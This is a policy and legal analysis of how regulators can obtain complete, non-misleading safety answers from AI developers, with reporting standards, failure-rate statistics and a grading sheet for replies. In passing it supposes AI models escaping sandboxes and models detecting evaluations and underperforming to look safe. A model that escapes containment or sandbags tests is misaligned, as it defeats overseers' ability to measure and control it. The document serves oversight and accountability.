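Sigma-Aldrich identified iCap as relevant within two hours. On a call on 5 June 2015, three days before answering the first two questions, it decided not to disclose the project. That September, one of its staff worried that the buyer might later claim iCap, and the company listed it as an excluded asset in the contract of sale, giving the buyer information that it had withheld from the regulator.

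The company argued that its statement about agreements was literally true because it covered only products already on sale and agreements mainly about the business being sold. The Commission disputed the facts and held that the statement would have been misleading even if true, because the question used the word "any" and the company didn't mention its narrower meaning in the reply. That narrower meaning depended on the words "formal", "current" and "dedicated", none of which was in the question. A developer that answered "our commercial models escaped six times" would be narrowing the question in much the same way.

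### How far do the merger cases carry over?

The European Commission defines incorrect information as information that doesn't reflect reality. It considers information misleading if it is so incomplete that it reasonably suggests a situation other than the real one, even if it is accurate taken alone. Under this definition, an omission is misleading only if it creates a false picture. In a footnote to the Sigma-Aldrich decision, the Commission accepted that incomplete information was not in itself an infringement under the provisions it was applying.

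Article 101 of the AI Act goes further because it lists "incomplete" as a separate fault. Suppose the developer had replied "Nine: six by Alder and three by Birch" and ignored the question about what it changed. The reasoning in the merger cases might not cover this reply, because the gap is obvious and misleads nobody, but the reply is still incomplete under the AI Act.

The merger cases may be too strict a guide in another respect. The Commission has only weeks to decide on a simple merger, and it takes that time pressure into account when judging whether a reply is misleading. It also relies on a duty of "full and honest disclosure" that merger law places on companies seeking approval. A developer could point out that it isn't asking for approval and that officials supervising AI models have time to send a second question.

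GE similarly argued that officials should have asked again if they were unsure. The European Commission rejected this argument, partly because officials had already asked repeatedly and partly because GE was responsible for filling in the form correctly. The first reason would apply to an AI developer that had received several requests on the same point, but the second is harder to apply to AI developers.

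These are also the Commission's own decisions, and under the AI Act the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Does the omission have to matter?

The missing information doesn't have to change the regulator's decision. The Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp after considering what would follow if matching were possible, so the wrong answer made no difference to the outcome. GE's merger also went through without conditions once the Commission knew about the turbine. Only in the Sigma-Aldrich case did the Commission find that the result would have been different, because it would have required the company to transfer iCap to the buyer. That case brought the smallest of the three fines. (The legal maximum depends on turnover, so the amounts are a poor ranking of how serious the cases were.)

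But errors must also be "material", according to a court ruling cited by the European Commission, meaning that they risk having a significant impact on its assessment. This depends on what officials could reasonably have thought they needed at the time. An AI developer therefore couldn't excuse omitting the Birch escapes by showing afterwards that its safeguards were lawful. In the Commission's view, a company also may not leave out facts because it privately thinks they are irrelevant. If it thinks the question is too broad, it should say so in the reply.

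In Britain, the word "material" limits only the duty to be accurate. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (2024) warns that an incomplete response to even part of a question can count as a failure to comply. Rule 37(a)(4) does not use the word "material". American courts deal with unimportant questions earlier, by limiting parties to questions that are relevant and proportionate to the case.

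### Does a later correction cure it?

In the EU, correcting an answer does not undo the infringement, because the Commission treats the breach as complete when the company submits the wrong information. GE withdrew its notification after three weeks and filed a new one that described the turbine, but the Commission still fined it.

Disclosing the information elsewhere doesn't help much either. Sigma-Aldrich argued that it had revealed iCap in earlier presentations, but the European Commission requires correct information in the relevant part of the reply, not just in a meeting or an annex. On that approach, a developer that mentioned Birch to officials informally in March can't leave it out of a written answer in August. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) is slightly less strict. It lets a company refer to other documents that Ofcom already holds, provided that Ofcom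 doesn't need them to interpret the answer.

The Australian and American rules give a correction more effect. X Corp and eSafety agreed that X's breach ended the day it sent a fuller reply, so the correction limited how long the breach lasted but did not erase it. In US litigation, a party that learns its answer was materially incomplete or incorrect must generally correct it if the other side doesn't already have the correct information. If the party answers only after the other side has asked the court to intervene, it must usually pay the other side's costs of making that request.

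The EU's approach could discourage a developer from reporting a mistake that nobody else has noticed. The Commission did reduce Facebook's fine for cooperating, but only because the company admitted the infringement during the proceedings and gave up some procedural rights. None of the three cases shows how the Commission would treat a company that found its own error and reported it the next day.

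### Whose knowledge counts, and how hard must the company look?

The European Commission judges whether a reply is misleading by how officials would reasonably understand it, regardless of what the company intended. It can fine the company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it can prove this by showing that the company "cannot be unaware" of what it was doing.

It is therefore a poor defence for a company to say that the person who drafted the reply didn't know the facts. In the Facebook case, the Commission relied on what staff knew. In the GE case, it rejected the argument that using lawyers should reduce the fine. The invented lawyer made the company's position worse by not speaking to Birch's team, because asking them was the obvious thing to do. These rules cover more than evasion in the ordinary sense, since a company can also be punished for being merely careless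 with what its own staff knew.

There is a limit to what counts as the company's knowledge. CMS's *Violation of merger control procedural rules* explains that the Commission dropped its case against Merck because Merck had no access to Sigma-Aldrich's research projects before the purchase went through. By the same logic, a developer wouldn't be negligent merely because a business customer had seen its model misbehave and told nobody.

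The EU cases offer a general standard for how hard a company must search for information. It must act as a "diligent" operator, use all the information available to it and contact the Commission if it is unsure of its obligations. The company's experience also matters: GE had been through many merger reviews, so it could hardly claim to find the form confusing. AI developers answering the first requests under Article 91 can more plausibly claim inexperience, though they could have asked what a question meant.

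Ofcom gives much more practical instructions. A company should:

- consider every system and place where the information might be stored, and search them
- answer every part of every question
- explain any gap and describe the searches it made
- point out any doubts about accuracy
- have a suitably senior manager sign off the reply, if it is an established business.

This guidance isn't binding, but Ofcom will consider a missing internal check when deciding whether to act over a bad answer. The instruction to describe searches is particularly useful for AI. If the developer had written "we searched Alder's incident log", an official could have asked why it had searched only that log.

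The Australian test is what a company is capable of reporting, and its wording doesn't mention effort. Suppose Birch's escapes appear only in millions of lines of raw computer logs, and counting them would take two engineers a month. The developer is in a sense capable of counting them, but a court might well consider how much time the notice allowed. In the US, a lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing an answer, so a judge would have to decide whether a month of work was reasonable for that lawsuit.

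### Is a true but uninformative answer unlawful?

In a hypothetical case, a regulator asks a developer what its safety staff tested last quarter, and the developer replies that "they tested our model's safeguards". The reply is true but omits that 30 of the staff's 200 attempts to get the model's help with cyberattacks succeeded.

A fine for this answer would be hard to defend, because the question didn't mention the method, the number of attempts or the results. The European Commission could reasonably argue that the answer is incomplete, since anyone asking what a safety team tested wants to know more than "safeguards". But in the Sigma-Aldrich case the Commission itself insisted that the scope of the question determines the answer required. It used that principle against a company that had answered too narrowly, and the same principle should protect a company that answered everything in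 a loosely worded question.

The same reply would be plainly incomplete if the regulator had asked the developer to list each test, the risk it covered, the number of attempts and the number that got past the safeguards. The facts and the reply are the same in both cases, so whether the reply is complete depends on what the regulator asked.

The vague reply could be unlawful even under the loose question if the developer added a page of figures on three other tests, all of which the model passed. An official would naturally assume that the cyberattack test had produced nothing worth reporting, so the reply would be misleading. The Commission reasoned like this about Sigma-Aldrich's list of excluded assets. The list was so careful, with some items included "for the avoidance of doubt", that it suggested nothing else was missing.

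None of the merger fines punished vagueness alone. The European Commission fined GE for the false statement in the form. It also called one of GE's letters "unnecessarily evasive and vague", because the letter discussed a "hypothetical 10-12MW" turbine when GE had already offered customers a 12-megawatt one, but it used the letter only as background. Ofcom's listed examples of fines include £1.05 million for the company behind OnlyFans and £1.875 million for TikTok, both for inaccurate information.

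Australia has come closest to treating vagueness as a breach. eSafety warned Google over generic answers because they didn't adequately answer specific questions. The capability test doesn't remove the need for such questions, because a company's duty is to comply with the notice it received, even if it could say much more about its safeguards.

American judges have the most room to act, because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(a)(4) covers evasive answers as well as incomplete ones. A judge could find that "our model's safeguards" evades the obvious point of the question and order the developer to say what its staff did. The risk of overreaching is small, since the developer usually just has to give a better answer at first and perhaps pay the other side's costs. The European Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article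 101 of the EU AI Act, so a court would probably want a clearer breach before upholding one.

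## What must an answer about AI safety contain to be informative?

If a regulator asks a vague question, a developer may answer it lawfully just by calling its testing "extensive". To ask a more precise question, the regulator has to know which details would make the answer useful. These details differ for evaluations, safeguards, incidents and monitoring after release.

Existing documents already list much of what an informative answer should contain. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists what developers should report about models with systemic risk. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, even for a developer that has signed it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed list for evaluations that test whether a model could help someone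 make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed this reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Most items have a minimum level and a level for full credit, and McCaslin and colleagues think much of the standard would also suit other fields, such as cybersecurity.

### Evaluation results

If a developer reports only that its model scored 12% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, a regulator can't tell whether that is reassuring, because almost any omitted detail could change what the score means.

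The 12% figure may come from a different version of the model than the one on sale, because developers often test a model before they finish training it. McCaslin and colleagues expect a report to identify the versions tested and state whether any of them is identical to the released one. If none is, the report must estimate how much more or less capable the released version is to receive full credit.

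The score also depends on which safeguards were on. A model that refuses most of the questions will score badly even if it could answer them, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can still get the answers. A regulator should ask for scores both with and without safeguards, because the unprotected version doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in which the protected version of an OpenAI model did better.

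An answer about independent testing has to state who ran the test and what access they had. Without those details, "independent experts tested our model" could describe a team that spent a month with an unprotected version, or three people who used the public chatbot for an afternoon. Under the Code, testers should have adequate access, which may include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

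How hard the testers tried to draw out what a model can do matters as much as who they were. Specialists call this work elicitation. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% when the testers give it extra supporting software and more computing time and count only the best of five answers.

Counting a test as passed if any of several attempts succeeds can by itself greatly raise a model's reported success rate. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time, and a developer could truthfully report either number. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reports with the Code's rules on elicitation, records one case of results based on five attempts. The Code requires testers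 to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, so for a weapons test a regulator needs to know whether the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the average score and usually the maximum too, because a single dangerous answer can do harm even when the typical answer is useless. They also expect reports to include the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. A score of 12% from one run of 25 questions means three correct answers, and a second run could easily produce one or six.

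Finally, a reader needs to know which score would have worried the developer, and whether the developer decided that before it saw the result. *STREAM* includes an item for results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes work, requires a pass mark for each quality before the scores are known, but its own trial had none. The system in the trial, which writes reports, averaged 0.92 out of 1. If every pass mark had been 0.80, it would have failed on two qualities, one of which was how well it described limitations. A developer that sets no pass mark in advance could later choose one that its model meets.

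The pass mark means little unless it affects a decision. The Code requires a developer to explain why it considers the risk acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation, and how it decided to go ahead. If a developer released a model that had exceeded its limit, the regulator will learn more from the developer's reason for releasing it than from the model's score.

### What is "we found no failures" worth?

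It depends almost entirely on the number of trials. Suppose a safeguard fails on a proportion p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

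p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 20 clean trials, the safeguard could still fail about one time in seven. After 300, it could fail one time in a hundred. Without n, the sentence is empty, since it is equally true of a developer that made ten attempts and one that made ten thousand. (For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.)

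Even a low bound on the success rate of each attempt may not be very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might report 300 trials that consist of 20 requests repeated 15 times each. If the model responds similarly each time it gets the same request, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 20 would, and the bound is closer to 13.9% than 1.0%. An informative answer includes the number of trials and the number of different requests.

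The bound also holds only for attempts like those in the test. If testers asked plainly for help with a cyberattack, 3,000 refusals are very weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who splits the task into harmless-looking pieces. A developer can improve its result by using attempts that are easier to refuse, so its answer should describe the test methods alongside the number.

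Even full results are harder to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested. A model could behave well in all 300 trials because it detected that they were trials. The Code treats underperforming after detecting an evaluation as a form of deception, and requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk. The arithmetic can't correct for test detection, but a regulator can ask what the developer did to look for it.

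### Safeguards

Developers often answer questions about safeguards by listing them, such as a filter on requests, a filter on answers and training the model to refuse. The list describes the design, but a regulator also needs to know how well each safeguard works, including the share of attacks that get through, the methods the attackers used and the hours they spent. The regulator must also know where each safeguard applies, because a filter in the developer's own chatbot may be absent when another business builds on the same model. The makers of AI companions who couldn't give eSafety an error rate had described only the design of their safeguards.

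McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the detail to expect with an invented example of a good answer. In it, the developer names three safeguards and reports that its staff used 47 techniques to make the model ignore its rules, 39 to get round the filters and three to recover knowledge that training had removed. The work took 240 person-hours over six weeks. With those figures, an outside specialist can judge whether the effort resembled a serious attack.

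The European Commission's Code adds a useful comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at its most capable. Suppose a model gives useful help on 3% of harmful requests with its safeguards on. If the figure without them is 60%, the safeguards are preventing nearly all of the harmful help, and a newly discovered way around them would be an emergency. If the figure without them is 4%, the model can't do much harm yet, and the test hardly shows whether the safeguards work. A developer that reports only the 3% figure hides which case applies.

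The Code also requires a developer to describe the limitations of its safeguards and to consider how likely they are to become less effective. A test from March may be a poor guide to how well the safeguards work in December, when attackers have had nine more months to practise. The answer should therefore give the date of the test and list any successful attacks the developer has learned of since.

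### Incidents

For a single incident, the Code is fairly thorough. It requires a developer to report, as far as it knows:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its role
- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that authorities do
- the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed
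- related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The last two items can wait for a later report. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. If the developer lacks some of the information, it must record what is missing. The Commission turned these requirements into a form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

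Completed incident forms don't show how many incidents there were in total, so an answer about incidents in general also needs to state the number counted in the period, how the developer defined an incident and how it looked for them.

The upper-bound calculation for trials with no failures also applies to reviews of sampled records. Suppose a developer ran 50,000 tests in which a model could have tried to leave its sandbox. Staff read the records of 300 tests chosen at random and found no escapes. "We have found no escapes" is true, but the upper bound is 1.0%, so there could have been about 500 escapes. If staff chose the 300 because they looked interesting, or if software checked every record for only one known type of escape, the bound doesn't apply and the regulator needs a different explanation of what the finding covers.

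### Monitoring after release

The Code lists 11 examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and log analysis that protects privacy. A developer could copy these four into a reply without revealing whether anyone reads the user feedback.

An answer about monitoring is more useful if it states what the developer monitors and what happens after an alert. For example, a hypothetical developer might write: "Our software checks every conversation in our own app, but none from the 40 businesses that run the model on their own computers. From April to June it raised 1,200 alerts about cyberattacks. Staff reviewed 300, confirmed 45 and closed 31 accounts." The regulator can tell from this that staff have not reviewed 900 alerts, that 14 confirmed cases did not lead to a closed account, and that the developer does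 not monitor the model's use by 40 customers. The statement "We monitor our models continuously" would be just as true but would include none of these facts.

An answer should give as much attention to what the developer can't observe as to its results. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't see most of what people do with the model, but it can still describe what it knows from other sources, such as public forums or reports from researchers.

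Two other parts of the Code give officials facts they can check fairly easily. Developers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. In its answer, a developer can state how many evaluators it used and what access each received. Developers should also update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and keep a log of what changed and why. If a developer reports thousands of alerts but its log records no changes, it should be able to explain why none of the alerts affected its view of the risk.

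### What the EU's documents cover

The main reporting document under the Code is the Model Report, which a developer should normally give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with details of the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples are probably the hardest part to answer evasively, because an official can read them and judge whether the testing was serious. Only national security laws can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy.

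The Code's list of contents doesn't expressly include the number of trials or the margin of error. A proper description of how the developer conducted an evaluation should include both, but a regulator that wants them would be wise to ask for them specifically. Smaller companies may also give less detail.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, so that they can supply them on request. A signatory would therefore find it hard to claim credibly to the AI Office that it had no record of how it tested a model on sale.

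Another official form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, is much less useful for judging safety. It covers the model's identity, design, training data, computing and energy use. The AI Office's version requires the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, and the form recommends 20 words on the model's general architecture and 400 on how the developer trained it. It has no fields for evaluation results, tests of safeguards or incidents. The form omits these because it belongs to a separate chapter on transparency, which also applies to developers of less capable models. A developer could complete every field accurately and still tell an official almost nothing about how safe the model is.

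### How much do developers disclose unasked?

Regulators can use public disclosures to judge roughly how much an answer must add to what a developer already publishes. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM, 2025) checks companies' disclosures against 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, on one flagship model each. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

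| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither shared any information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. Most companies with the most advanced models are in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

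The overall score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a poor guide to safety disclosure. Only ten of its 100 indicators cover risks and model safeguards, while 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored around five times as many points on those 34, on average, as the others. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored higher, so the index partly measures effort. It also covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

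Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish evaluation results but explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap could make a good safety result meaningless, because a model may refuse the exact attacks in its training data and fail on new ones. Usage and impact after release were among the least transparent subjects. A regulator can therefore expect the published material to contain scores, and can concentrate its questions on methods, overlap, and usage and impact after release.

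### A grading sheet

An official can turn these contents into a short sheet for each question and mark every element as answered, partly answered or missing. Here is a question to the invented developer about Alder, the model it sells:

"Describe your latest test of whether Alder's safeguards stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. State which version was tested and whether it is the one on sale. Say who ran the test, what access they had, what methods they used and how long they spent. Give the number of attempts and the number that got through, with the margin of error. State what limit you had set, when you set it, and what you decided."

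Three possible replies:

- **Reply A:** "Independent experts tested Alder extensively and found no failures, so we released it."
- **Reply B:** "Our red team spent two weeks testing Alder 2.1. None of its 20 attempts got through, so we released it."
- **Reply C:** "From 4 to 22 May, six of our staff tested Alder 2.1, the version now on sale, with the access of an ordinary customer. They sent 300 different requests, using role-play, translation and tasks split into small steps. Fifteen got through (5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%). We had set a limit of 2% on 2 April. We released the model anyway on 1 June and began reviewing suspicious accounts by hand."

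| Element | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, and whether it is on sale | Missing | Partly | Answered |
| Testers and their access | Partly | Partly | Answered |
| Methods and time | Missing | Partly | Answered |
| Number of attempts | Missing | Answered | Answered |
| Result and margin of error | Partly | Partly | Answered |
| Limit, and when the developer set it | Missing | Missing | Answered |
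| Decision | Answered | Answered | Answered |

Reply C gets full marks even though it contains the worst news, that the developer broke its own limit. Discord's answer to eSafety about livestreams likewise shows that a full reply can reveal poor safety. Reply B sounds safer, but it doesn't rule out the same problem, because a safeguard that fails on 5% of attempts still has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a failure.

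A list of the missing elements is more useful than a total score, because regulators can ask about each one in a follow-up question. A total can also hide a serious omission: a reply could cover six of the seven elements but leave out the number of attempts, and its "no failures" would still be worthless.

The sheet's main weakness is that a developer can tailor a weak evaluation to it. The developer could choose 300 easy requests, set a generous limit of 10% well in advance and report both honestly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their own standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the underlying evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which combines published evaluation records in a common format, similarly doesn't assess whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. It also warns that a format can entrench its makers' idea of a complete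 evaluation. If officials ask for the same seven elements every year, developers may learn to report those seven well and stop recording anything else.

Random samples of the attempts, like those in the Model Report, would help an official see that the 300 requests were easy. But they wouldn't show that the developer had done worse on a harder test a month earlier and had then run this easier one so that it could truthfully call the better result its latest.

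## When may a developer decline to answer, or say that it does not know?

A developer has several lawful grounds for declining to answer, but few of them let it keep a fact about its own model from the regulator. It can object that the regulator doesn't need the information, that an answer would amount to a confession, or that a document contains legal advice. Trade secrets and security usually justify limiting who else sees an answer. A developer may also say that it doesn't know, if that is true, but it should then show that it looked for the answer. The European rulings on these points come from competition law, merger law and public access to documents, because no EU court has yet ruled on a request under the AI Act.

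### Vague and excessive requests

In March 2011 the European Commission, which suspected cement makers of coordinating prices and sharing out markets, sent HeidelbergCement 94 pages of questions about ten years of transactions in twelve countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole request in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) because the Commission had explained its purpose in a few generic lines. These didn't make clear which products or conduct it was investigating, so neither the company nor a judge could check whether the Commission needed the information.

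A developer that receives forty questions under the heading "compliance with the AI Act" could complain that it can't tell whether a question about the pay of its security staff relates to a legal duty. The Commission can question AI developers without suspecting a breach so, unlike in a cartel case, it wouldn't have to describe a suspected infringement. But it would presumably have to name the duty it was checking.

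The ruling depended heavily on timing. The cement request came more than two years after the first inspections, when the Commission already knew enough to be specific. A court would probably accept a more general explanation from the Commission for the August 2026 questionnaires, which were the first of their kind, than for the November questions, which were about incidents it knew of.

More recently, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, has given the Commission broad discretion over what it can request. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* (2026) describes the court's June 2026 rulings on the French media groups Vivendi and Lagardère. The Commission had told Vivendi to search nearly four years of messages from 15 people, using about a hundred search terms and including any personal phone used even once for work. The court held that the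 Commission had to state the purpose of its investigation but didn't have to justify each search term or each person. It also held that a heavy workload wasn't enough to invalidate the request. Vivendi has said it will appeal.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to do better by challenging particular search terms, people or periods than by attacking a whole request. Going to court is also slow. HeidelbergCement won its case almost five years after receiving the questions, and suing doesn't normally suspend the duty to answer. A developer with a good objection to one question is therefore wise to raise it before the deadline and answer the others on time.

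A developer can't justify withholding information merely by citing foreign law. Lagardère argued that French criminal law prevented it from handing over employees' private messages, but the General Court replied that EU law takes precedence over national law. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an American developer citing American law, but the developer would still need to identify the law and explain exactly what it forbids, since the court has rejected a claim about Chinese law for lack of proof. Ofcom takes a similar approach in Britain.

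### Answers that would admit guilt

In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that the Commission may not compel a company to give answers that "might involve an admission" of an infringement that the Commission has to prove. For example, the Commission could not require a chemicals company suspected of price-fixing to give details of every step it had considered or taken to support price initiatives.

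This is much narrower than a right to silence. A later ruling published by BAILII, a legal database, held that companies have no absolute right to silence. Another, on Lexploria, requires a company under investigation to cooperate actively and provide all information about the subject of the investigation. Companies must answer factual questions even if the Commission can use the facts against them.

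An AI regulator could easily ask a forbidden question by accident, such as "Which serious incidents did you unlawfully fail to report?", which invites a confession. The regulator could instead ask the developer for facts, namely a list of every serious incident and the dates the developer discovered and reported it, and then work out which reports were late.

Wahl (2015), one of the court's official advisers, argued in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission* that a company could refuse to answer even some factual questions. His example was whether the company's representatives agreed to raise prices at a particular meeting, since answering "yes" would be a confession. On his view, a developer might object to answering "Did you release the model after it exceeded your legal risk limit?" but would have a much weaker objection to providing the list of incidents. The court annulled the cement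 requests because they were poorly explained, so it didn't settle the point.

Wahl was also wary of questions that ask for a judgement. An AI developer would have some reason to refuse to answer "Were your safeguards adequate?" That objection is less useful when a regulator requests the developer's existing risk assessment, because the developer had to write it anyway.

In the United States, companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, although their executives do.

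### Legal advice, and how companies stretch it

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It is one of the few grounds that let a developer withhold a document from the regulator altogether. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* (2025) accepts privilege, but not confidentiality, as a reason for withholding information.

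Keeping legal advice confidential from regulators makes a developer more likely to ask a lawyer whether its safeguards meet the law, and so probably improves compliance. The scope of this protection varies by country. In competition cases, the EU courts protect advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not from in-house lawyers, whereas American law can protect both. A Californian developer may therefore worry that a memo it gives an EU regulator will lose its protection in an American lawsuit.

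Legal privilege covers the lawyer's advice but not the facts the client gave the lawyer. Suppose a developer's lawyers write a memo on whether 30 successful attacks on its safeguards put the developer in breach of the AI Act. The developer can withhold the memo but must still disclose the attacks. That shouldn't change if the developer commissioned the test that found them through a law firm.

Companies have an incentive to label too much as privileged. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training staff to copy lawyers into sensitive business emails so that the emails would look privileged. In April 2025 the judge in a separate case about online advertising criticised Google for misusing the privilege.

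A regulator can limit improper claims of legal privilege without reading the advice by asking for a log of each withheld document, with its date, author, recipients and the reason it was withheld. Similarly, in the Vivendi case, journalists could redact or withdraw documents that revealed a source, and the company had to list what was missing. If a developer's log shows 200 withheld test reports written by engineers for other engineers, an official has good reason to question the claim of privilege.

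### Limits in American law

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court let American agencies demand information merely to reassure themselves that a company was obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. This remains the basic test in 2026. Courts do refuse to enforce excessive demands, but a company generally has to show that complying would seriously disrupt its business. A large developer would struggle to show that answering a few dozen questions would do so.

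A regulator's motive can matter more than the amount of work needed to answer its request. Media Matters, a media-monitoring nonprofit, had reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information on the nonprofit's finances, newsgathering and editorial decisions, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. In October an appeals court voted two to one against lifting the block, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

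That case ended without a final ruling. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew its demand on 16 April 2026, three days after the appeals court heard the case, and said that a settlement with advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a loss in court. The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May.

An AI developer that had publicly criticised the government could make a similar argument if it then received a burdensome demand. It would need evidence of retaliation, such as officials' public statements, because the timing could be a coincidence. It might also be able to sue before the agency tried to enforce the demand. Media Matters argued that a Supreme Court decision for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre supported this (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

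A company can also argue that a reporting requirement violates its free speech rights by making it express opinions on contested subjects. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment for that reason. California agreed in February 2025 to stop enforcing those parts of the law.

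The ruling could help a developer that had to publish its definition of political extremism. It is much less useful against a confidential question about how many times a model escaped, since a count isn't an opinion. Developers could reply that "escape" is a contested term, but a regulator can answer by defining it and asking only for events that fit the definition.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

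The law mostly protects developers' secrets by restricting what the regulator does with an answer, rather than by letting developers decline to give one. These secrets are worth protecting because a full answer about a model's training could save a competitor months of work, and one about its safeguards could help an attacker get past them.

In a 1994 case published by Lexploria, a Dutch electricity company had to give the Commission a document containing business secrets. The Court of Justice explained that the company could cite secrecy to challenge a later decision to pass the document to national authorities. An AI developer may need the same distinction between giving information to a regulator and having it passed on, because the AI Office can share information about a model with national officials who supervise products built on it.

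The Australian order sealed X's replies from the public, but eSafety and the judges kept full access and could still assess whether X had answered. Wheelahan took into account the risk that disclosure would help people avoid detection, and that X had supplied the information in confidence and under threat of a penalty.

Under Article 9 of its July 2026 procedural rules, the European Commission can set a deadline for a developer to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document or passage by passage. It can also require a redacted version and a short description of what the developer removed. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A developer that marks every file confidential could therefore lose protection for the few that deserve it. Before disclosing material over a developer's objection, the Commission must give reasons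 and at least a week's notice.

Article 9 covers only information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened with a view to a possible fine. It had opened no such proceedings against an AI developer by early December 2026, so the article didn't yet apply to the replies it had received. If proceedings follow, there may be a dispute over whether the article covers those earlier replies. It protects information obtained "for the purposes of" the proceedings, but it also lets the Commission demand justifications for documents already "in its file". Outside such proceedings, Article 78 of the AI Act still requires officials to protect trade secrets.

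The rules on access to the file give developers a more specific worry. If the Commission accuses one developer, that company's outside lawyers and outside technical experts can normally see every document on the file without redactions, including documents from competitors, provided they sign confidentiality terms. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm.

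Developers can fairly add that a duty of confidentiality doesn't stop hackers. Google warned Ofcom that criminals could use information about its systems to game them. Ofcom replied that it takes security extremely seriously and that unlawful disclosure is a crime. The threat of prosecution may deter an official from leaking, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. If a regulator stores detailed answers from ten leading developers, an attacker can also look for all of them in one place.

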